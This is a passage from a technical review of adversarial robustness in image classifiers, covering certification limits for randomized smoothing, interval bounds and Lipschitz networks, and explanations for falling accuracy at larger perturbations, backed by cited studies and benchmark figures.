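| 1.5 | 34.8% | 29.4% | 33.6% |
| 2.0 | 0% | 24.0% | 17.0% |

The adaptive method never beats the better of the two fixed levels, even though its classifier had extra fine-tuning. Its advantage is that one system covers the whole range of radii. Compared with a fixed σ of 0.5, it loses up to 4.4 points at small radii and gains 17 points at a radius of 2.0.

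The network that chooses the noise level probably limits the gain. It must also be smoothed, with noise at least as strong as the strongest level it can choose, or its own certificate would cap the final radius. Even when an image is recognisable only under light noise, the network therefore has to choose that level from heavily noised copies of the image.

### From L2 to L∞

Smoothing's certified accuracy falls much faster when the radius is measured in L∞, because for an image of d numbers, an L2 radius R guarantees an L∞ radius of only R/√d. For R = 1.0:

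- A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so √d is 55.4 and the guarantee covers 1/55.4, or about 4.6/255.
- A 224-pixel ImageNet image has 150,528 numbers, so √d is 388 and the guarantee covers only about 0.66/255.

Covering the usual ImageNet L∞ limit of 4/255 requires an L2 radius of 6.1. With 100,000 samples, certifying that radius requires a noise level σ of at least 1.6, well above what researchers normally use. On CIFAR-10, an L2 radius of 1.75 covers the L∞ limit of 8/255. The best network in Sun and colleagues' comparison certifies 23.1% of images at that radius, while plain IBP certifies 35.3% at 8/255.

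Changing the shape of the noise doesn't help much. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, studied several noise distributions and norms in which the p-th powers of the changes are summed. For p above 2, the largest certifiable radius shrinks at least as fast as

1 / d^(1/2 − 1/p)

For L∞, where 1/p is zero, this factor is 1/√d, the same as in the simple conversion. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) proves a similar limit for any smoothing method that knows only the top class's share of the vote. Gaussian noise achieves the best possible dependence on d, up to a constant factor.

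One bound on the L2 radius also contains a factor of 1/√d, but at a fixed σ it doesn't shrink as images get larger. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) quotes this result by Wu and colleagues, which limits the L2 radius to about 5/√d times the typical length of the noise. The length of Gaussian noise grows as σ√d, so the factors of √d cancel and leave a limit of about 5σ.

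Larger images might also tolerate more noise, because neighbouring pixels carry similar information. This would offset the L∞ conversion only if σ could grow in proportion to √d, or seven times as much noise on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10. Researchers use similar noise levels on both.

These limits apply to the proof, and a particular trained network may be much more robust than the proof can show. Yang and colleagues suggest collecting more information about the network. One algorithm that did so gave larger radii but ran 100 times slower. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) points to double sampling, which also measures the vote under a second noise distribution.

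### What interval bounds cannot certify exactly

Interval bound propagation (IBP) works directly in L∞ but loses precision when a layer combines neurons. This happens even for |x|, which a ReLU network can compute as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For x between −1 and 1, IBP gives a range of 0 to 2, while the true range is 0 to 1.

Rewriting the network doesn't solve this in general. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) cites a proof that some convex piecewise linear functions can't be represented by any ReLU network that IBP analyses exactly. IBP can be exact for such functions of one variable if they are monotonic. Relaxations that consider several neurons together can be exact for all piecewise linear functions of one variable, using a network with a single layer.

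*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) proved that even for simple classification datasets of three points on a line, no ReLU network allows IBP to prove every robustness statement that is true of the data. For example, if the two outer points belong to one class and the middle point to another, the score has to change direction, as |x| does. The limit is stricter for networks with a single hidden layer, where IBP can't prove the required robustness at all for some simple datasets. For deeper networks, the theorem rules out proving every true statement but doesn't establish how close a network can come.

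Whether tighter bounds are worthwhile in practice depends on the perturbation size. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) trained a small CIFAR-10 network at many perturbation sizes and measured how tight its bounds were. Tight bounds required constraints that severely lowered clean accuracy. At perturbation sizes up to about 1.3/255, these constraints also lowered certified accuracy, but from about 2.6/255 the benefit of tighter bounds outweighed the loss in clean accuracy.

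As ε grows, keeping the intervals narrow leaves the network less flexible. In Mao and colleagues' tests, clean accuracy fell by 19 points between 2/255 and 8/255 with IBP, while with PGD training it fell by 10. Wider networks recover a little accuracy. In the 2023 experiments, doubling one network's width raised its certified accuracy at 2/255 from 60.87% to 62.03%.

### Does a small Lipschitz constant prevent a good fit?

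A Lipschitz network must separate the classes without letting its logits change quickly. A Lipschitz constant of 1 still allows any decision boundary, so this constraint doesn't by itself reduce accuracy. We can replace any two-class classifier's score with the distance to its boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. The predictions stay the same, the score changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, and the certified radius equals the robust radius. Brau and colleagues call networks designed for this property signed distance classifiers.

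The argument extends to more classes. A classifier can set the predicted class's logit to the distance from the input to the edge of that class's region, and set every other logit to zero. If two inputs lie in different regions at distances a and b from their edges, the inputs are at least a + b apart, while their logit vectors are only √(a² + b²) apart. So the Lipschitz constant is still at most 1, and the usual formula certifies 1/√2, or 71%, of the true radius.

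A real network also has to be able to represent such a function. Layers with constrained weights and ordinary ReLUs can't represent even |x| without flattening its slope. Brau and colleagues describe two solutions. Networks that sort their activations in groups can approximate any Lipschitz function, although the proof uses L∞ distances. Murari and colleagues showed in 2025 that ReLU networks with shortcut connections around their layers can also approximate any function with a Lipschitz constant of 1. Both results cover only functions with a single output, and the case with several outputs remains open.

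The conflict therefore seems to lie mainly in training. A certified radius of 0.5 requires a logit gap of 0.71. With ten classes and the other nine logits tied, softmax gives the predicted class a probability of only 18%. The cross-entropy loss therefore stays high even though the certified radius is already large, and training keeps pushing the gap wider. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 0.1 before the softmax raises the probability to 99%. The loss on this image is then close to zero, and training can concentrate on images that the network still misclassifies.

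A high temperature thus favours large radii over clean accuracy. Massena and colleagues also use temperature to control this trade-off in their segmentation networks, but with the opposite convention, so a high temperature favours accuracy.

*LiST* (2026) argues that fixing the Lipschitz constant at 1 often limits what the network can express and prevents large gaps between logits. In principle, fixing the constant doesn't limit expressiveness or certified radii, because multiplying a 1-Lipschitz network's logits by L gives a network with constant L and the same certified radii. The constraint may still hinder training in particular architectures.

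Some looseness also remains in the proof. The certificate multiplies the limits of all the layers, but there may be no single input that reaches all of them at once. Delattre and colleagues compared this product with the fastest change in the network's output they could find near CIFAR-10 images. The product was 37 and the measured value was 22 for a Lipschitz network trained without noise, compared with 23 billion and 235 for an ordinary 110-layer network. Using the exact local values in the proof could therefore make the Lipschitz network's certified radii at most about 1.7 times as large. For the ordinary network, almost all the potential gain would come from tightening the proof.

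## Why accuracy under attack falls at larger perturbations

Accuracy under attack also falls steeply as perturbations grow, and loose proofs can't explain that, because a successful attack is an actual error. Jiang and colleagues trained the JEM++ version of EB-JDAT at an L∞ size of 8/255 and then attacked it at four sizes, with two of the attacks described earlier:

| L∞ size | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, averaged gradients | Points lost per 1/255 (first attack) |
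|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 90.37% | 90.37% | – |
| 4/255 | 80.28% | 80.97% | 2.5 |
| 8/255 | 64.46% | 64.68% | 4.0 |
| 16/255 | 30.63% | 34.24% | 4.2 |
| 32/255 | 2.29% | 7.11% | 1.8 |

The loss is almost even between 4/255 and 16/255, and nothing special happens at the training size.

True robust accuracy cannot rise with ε, because a larger limit still allows every smaller perturbation. The curve of accuracy against ε shows how the robust radii are distributed. For about a third of all test images, the attack first succeeds between 8/255 and 16/255.

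Adversarial training covers only perturbations up to the size used in training. Suppose two networks give an image's true class a lead of 2 everywhere within 8/255, but the lead disappears at 9/255 in the first and at 20/255 in the second. Their training losses on this image are identical, so training does not favor the second network. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from MNIST, where a network trained at 0.3 has very little robustness at 0.4.

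### Training at the larger size

The obvious remedy is to train at the larger size. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, tried this on CIFAR-10 with four methods. AWP also perturbs the network's weights during training, and FAT ends each attack once it has fooled the network a set number of times. GAMA-PGD is a strong variant of PGD:

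| Method | Training size | Clean | AutoAttack, 8/255 | GAMA-PGD, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 8/255 | 81.12% | 48.58% | 15.77% |
| | 16/255 | 64.93% | 46.21% | 26.73% |
| FAT | 8/255 | 84.36% | 48.14% | 15.18% |
| | 16/255 | 75.27% | 47.34% | 22.93% |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 80.53% | 49.42% | 19.27% |
| | 16/255 | 75.30% | 35.12% | 10.10% |
| AWP | 8/255 | 80.47% | 49.87% | 19.66% |
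| | 16/255 | 71.63% | 40.55% | 15.92% |

Training at 16/255 lowered every method's clean accuracy by between 5 and 16 points. PGD training and FAT did become more robust at 16/255, but TRADES and AWP became less robust even at this perturbation size, which looks like a failure of optimisation. An earlier study by Shaeiri and colleagues found that the loss stops improving very early at large sizes. They propose training at 8/255, then continuing at 16/255 for only five epochs. Combined with AWP, this method scored 20.04% at 16/255, hardly more than AWP trained at 8/255.

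Addepalli and colleagues blame conflicting labels. At 16/255, an attacked frog can look partly like a deer, but the network still has to learn to call it a frog. Their own method, OA-AT, raises the training size gradually from 4/255 to 16/255. Above 12/255, it alternates between two kinds of attacked image:

- For one kind, the attack pays a penalty for visible change, and the network has to give the same prediction as on the clean image.
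- For the other kind, the attack has no such penalty. The training target mixes the prediction on the clean image with the prediction on a strongly attacked version, so the network may partly change its answer.

With the same small network as in the table, OA-AT reached 80.24% clean accuracy, 50.88% under AutoAttack at 8/255 and 22.73% under GAMA-PGD at 16/255. Its accuracy at 16/255 was three points higher than AWP's, and its clean accuracy was almost the same.

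One control experiment casts doubt on the conflicting-labels explanation. It removed both the penalty and the mixed target, leaving something close to ordinary adversarial training with a gradual schedule and several other refinements. This version had 77.16% clean accuracy and 24.93% accuracy under attack at 16/255. Compared with PGD training at 16/255, its accuracy under attack is less than two points lower and its clean accuracy is 12 points higher. Most of the drop in clean accuracy under PGD training therefore seems to come from how the training was run, with perhaps three points due to conflicting labels.

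With a larger network, OA-AT reached 26.57% under AutoAttack at 16/255. EB-JDAT reached a higher 30.63% without training on perturbations that large. However, that figure comes from a single attack, and EB-JDAT's evaluation has the unresolved problems described earlier. By either figure, the best networks lose well over half of their clean accuracy at 16/255.

### Too little data or too small a network

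Perhaps learning a robust classifier takes more examples, and the number grows with ε. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved this for a simple two-class model in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018). Each of the model's d input features carries a signal of about 1, positive for one class and negative for the other, plus noise whose standard deviation σ is proportional to d^(1/4).

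A single labelled example is enough for ordinary accuracy. If its values serve directly as the weights of a linear classifier, the error is at most 1%, because the signal adds up over all the inputs while the noise mostly cancels. But those weights consist largely of noise, and an L∞ attacker can exploit every one of them. The attack lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is roughly εσd. Averaging n examples divides the noise in the weights by √n. The clean score is about d, so the classifier survives only if εσd/√n stays below d. That requires

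n ≥ constant × ε² × √d

Doubling ε quadruples the number of training examples needed. Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no learning algorithm can succeed with many fewer. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, the expected robust error is close to one half, the same as that of a classifier that always gives the same answer.

Real networks show the pattern this predicts. Schmidt and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network fitted its training images almost perfectly even under attack, but its robust accuracy on test images was only 47%. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar gap at 8/255, with about 93% robust accuracy on training images and 44% on test images. Adding dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, narrowed the gap for TRADES from 43 to 26 points, but mostly by lowering accuracy on the training images.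 Robust test accuracy rose by less than four points.

Robustness is much easier to achieve on MNIST. Schmidt and colleagues attribute this to its pixels being nearly all black or white, which lets a network remove any moderate perturbation by rounding each pixel. In their model of such data, a classifier that rounds its inputs can learn to be robust with no more examples than ordinary learning needs.

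Two later works support the argument about data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) argues that robust classifiers that generalise well exist but are hard to learn from limited data. The lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) add that robustness also takes more parameters, because fitting the data with a smoother function requires a larger network.

How far would more of everything go? Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images, always at 8/255. They then fitted a formula for the loss. For synthetic images as good as real ones, with N parameters and D images, it is

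loss = 0.48 + 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 / D^0.23

Because the exponents are small, halving the last two terms takes about 18 times the parameters and 20 times the images, or roughly 370 times the computation. The constant 0.48 does not shrink with more parameters or images. It corresponds to about 90% robust accuracy on the straight line that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted between loss and accuracy.

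Bartoldson and colleagues used the formula to choose a network for the same computing budget as the previous record. The network was less than a third of the size of the record holder and scored 71.59% under AutoAttack, one percentage point higher. Their largest run produced the RobustBench leader mentioned earlier, with 73.71%. They estimate that matching human accuracy would take 10³⁰ operations, around a billion times as many as that run.

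The 90% plateau is much less certain than the slow progress, because it comes from extrapolating over nine orders of magnitude from one type of network and one training method. A second formula fits the same experiments about equally well, and its constant of 0.52 corresponds to a plateau of 87%. With the best synthetic images available at the time, the first formula levels off at about 84%. A better architecture or training method could change all of these numbers. Since every run used ε = 8/255, the formula doesn't show how the plateau depends on ε.

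### A built-in conflict with accuracy

More data would not help if robustness and accuracy required different classifiers. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that this can happen. In their example, one strong feature usually equals the label, +1 or −1, and many other features are each weakly correlated with it.

Suppose the strong feature is right 90% of the time, and each of 10,000 weak features equals 0.03 times the label plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging the weak features reduces the noise to 0.01, so the average has the right sign 99.87% of the time. An attacker with ε = 0.06 can shift every weak feature's mean from 0.03 times the label to −0.03 times the label, which drops accuracy to 0.13%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 90% of the time, both on clean inputs and under any attack with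 ε below 1. In this example, the robust classifier's clean accuracy is almost ten points lower, however much data there is.

The earlier comparisons seem to support this, since nearly every robust network in them has lower clean accuracy than a standard one. Tsipras and colleagues also report that robust networks learn features that match human perception better than those of standard networks.

Yang and colleagues object that classes of real images don't overlap as they do in this example. They measured the L∞ distance from each training image to the nearest one with a different label. If the classes are at least 2r apart, a perfectly accurate classifier exists that withstands every perturbation up to r. This classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest image. An image starts at least 2r from every other class, so after a perturbation of up to r it is still at least r from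 those classes and at most r from its own.

| Dataset | Smallest distance between classes | Largest size the theorem covers | Size in their experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.37 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.106 (27/255) | 0.031 (8/255) |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.047 (12/255) | 0.031 (8/255) |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.090 (23/255) | 0.005 |

(For SVHN and the ImageNet subset, they first set aside a few duplicates and very noisy images.)

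Accuracy and robustness therefore need not conflict on these images at a perturbation size of 8/255, or on CIFAR-10 even at 16/255. Yang and colleagues conclude that the conflict comes from current training methods and is not intrinsic.

The argument shows that a robust and accurate classifier exists, but not that anyone could learn it from 50,000 examples. The classifier in the proof has to know every image of each class in advance, including the test images. The argument also relies on L∞ distance, which is the largest difference in any single value, so two very similar photographs can be far apart because of one pixel. Yang and colleagues accept that the full distribution of images may contain closer pairs than those they measured.

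The stronger evidence against a built-in conflict between clean and robust accuracy is that both have risen together. Schmidt and colleagues' network had about 87% clean and 47% robust accuracy in 2018, and Bartoldson and colleagues' network has 93.68% and 73.71%. Some conflict may remain, but more data and computation removed much of what looked like one in 2018.

### Perturbations that change the true label

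A large enough perturbation turns an image into a picture of something else. A network that still predicts the original label is then wrong, but robust accuracy counts that prediction as correct.

Tramèr and colleagues tested whether perturbations of MNIST images can change the digit people see. For each of 100 digits, a program looked for a training image of another class that closely matched it after small shifts and rotations, then moved the digit towards that image within the perturbation limit. One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results. At an L∞ size of 0.3, at least 70% of them agreed on a new label for 21% of the automatic images and 26% of the handmade ones. At 0.4, they did so for 37% of the automatic images and 88% of the handmade ones.

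They then ran a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at 0.4. On the 100 automatic images, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the people only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, it agreed with them 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the label stays the same, and that label is wrong once a 3 has become a 5.

Such a network can still do well on the test set if it relies on features that people ignore. In MNIST, for instance, the number of bright pixels helps identify an 8 and is hard for an attacker to change. The test set doesn't contain the digits that would expose the mistake. Training with small rotations and shifts made networks' labels match people's more often, though still less often than an undefended network's did.

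For CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues cite one study in which perturbations of 25/255 reliably fooled people and another that used 32/255 to blend one class into another. Addepalli and colleagues found that many labels change at 32/255 and some at 16/255, with labels of low-contrast images changing at smaller perturbations. They regard perturbations of 8/255 as invisible.

Bartoldson and colleagues found that even perturbations of 8/255 can change an image's class. Three team members and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled the best network. They counted an image as valid if two of the four labelled it correctly or one person did so with high confidence. By that rule, 727 images no longer showed their original class. For 39% of those, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class.

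If people labeled all the other attacked images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46%. This is close to the plateau of the scaling formula, and Bartoldson and colleagues take the match as support for both figures. I would not rely on the match, because the plateau depends on which version of the formula one uses and the human figure comes from three people. The attack also did not cause all of their errors, since they still mislabeled roughly one in ten of the clean versions of the same images, where their accuracy was about 25 points higher.

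Label changes explain only part of the network's failures. Removing the 727 invalid images raises its robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, so it still fails on about a fifth of the images that people can recognise.

The same seems true at 16/255. Addepalli and colleagues used two gradient-free attacks, Square Attack and Ray-S, because these tend to leave the true label intact. The accuracy of their larger OA-AT network fell from 85.32% on clean images to 35.31% under these attacks and 26.57% under AutoAttack. Attacks that mostly preserve the label therefore account for 50 of the 59 points lost under AutoAttack. However, Addepalli and colleagues judged label preservation by looking at examples, and nobody labelled the full set.

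### Overlapping classes

Some images are ambiguous even without an attack, such as a blurred photograph that could show a cat or a dog, and no classifier can always label them correctly. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve, and Zhang and Sun (2024) argue in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* that it also limits robustness.

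Adding a random perturbation of at most ε to every image spreads each class out, so the classes overlap more and the Bayes error can't fall. A classifier that withstands the worst perturbation also withstands a random one, so its robust error can't be lower than the Bayes error of the spread-out classes. Zhang and Sun found that spreading the classes at ε = 0.15 raised the Bayes error from 8.54% to 9.24% on one two-dimensional artificial dataset and from 5.39% to 9.66% on another.

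For CIFAR-10, the calculated upper limit on certified accuracy is 67.49% at an L∞ perturbation size ε of 2/255. The interval-bound results given earlier are all below this limit, with AD-CERT the highest at 65.08%. The limit falls as ε grows.

But the formula behind the 67.49% counts more errors than the simple argument justifies, because it applies the perturbation twice. It first spreads the classes out, then counts every spread-out image within reach of the boundary as an error. Suppose class A lies evenly between −3 and −1 on a line, class B lies evenly between 1 and 3, and ε is 0.9. A classifier that splits them at 0 is right under every allowed perturbation, so the true ceiling is 100%. After spreading, the classes reach −0.1 and 0.1, and the formula counts everything between −0.8 and 0.8 as an error. That is about 7% of the spread-out data, so the formula gives a ceiling of 93%.

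The calculation also requires the density of each class. Zhang and Sun use kernel density estimation, which places a small probability distribution, called a kernel, on every known image and adds the kernels up. In 3,072 dimensions, with a few thousand images per class, the result depends heavily on the kernels' width, and wide kernels overlap even when the images don't.

Existing classifiers have probably passed the ceiling. Chen and colleagues' diffusion classifier certified 70.7% of CIFAR-10 images at an L2 radius of 0.5, which covers every L∞ perturbation up to 2.3/255. Their test set was small, so the true figure could be four points lower. But Bartoldson and colleagues' network keeps 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack with perturbations four times as large. The ceiling could hold only if AutoAttack missed successful perturbations on a large share of the images.

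Zhang and Sun respond to the finding that classes are well separated by noting that photographs lose information and that people in a relabelling study disagreed about more than a third of the CIFAR-10 images. This disagreement doesn't translate directly into lost accuracy, since the test set gives each image one label, and Zhang and Sun put the ordinary Bayes error at only 3% to 5% for CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) extends the argument to classifiers that only have to withstand most perturbations. The limit on their accuracy is the same as the limit for full robustness within a much smaller distance, so it is far less strict.

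### Which explanation applies at which size

At a perturbation size of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the best network misclassifies about 26% of attacked images. Roughly 7 of those 26 percentage points come from invalid images, which people can no longer recognise, and some of these may have been ambiguous before the attack. The other 19 points come from images that people can still recognise. The most likely reason for most of these errors is a shortage of data, computation or good training methods.

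The same shortage of training examples should be worse at 16/255, since the number needed grows with ε² in Schmidt and colleagues' model. Perturbations that change an image's true label also become more common, but probably not common enough to explain most of the loss in accuracy.

If two images with different labels are less than 2ε apart, perturbations of size at most ε can turn both into the same image, and any classifier will then be wrong about at least one of them. This becomes possible for the closest pairs of images at an ε of about 27/255. Many perturbed images also look like another class by that point. Even a classifier that always agreed with people would therefore score well below 100% at 32/255, so EB-JDAT's 2.29% accuracy there is a poor measure of how badly it fails.

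Several measurements could separate the explanations:

- **Robust accuracy on the training images at 16/255.** If it is high while test accuracy is low, the network needs more data. If the network can't even fit its training images, the cause is its size, the optimisation or conflicting labels.
- **Clean and robust accuracy as the training set grows.** With a built-in conflict, one would eventually have to stop rising or fall as the other improved. At 8/255 this hasn't happened yet.
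- **Human labels for attacked images at each size.** Scoring the network against these labels would remove the effect of label changes. Three labellers are too few, and the images should include those on which the attack failed.
- **Human labels for the same images before the attack.** Overlapping classes and label changes both predict a plateau that more data can't raise, but only overlapping classes make people disagree about the clean images.
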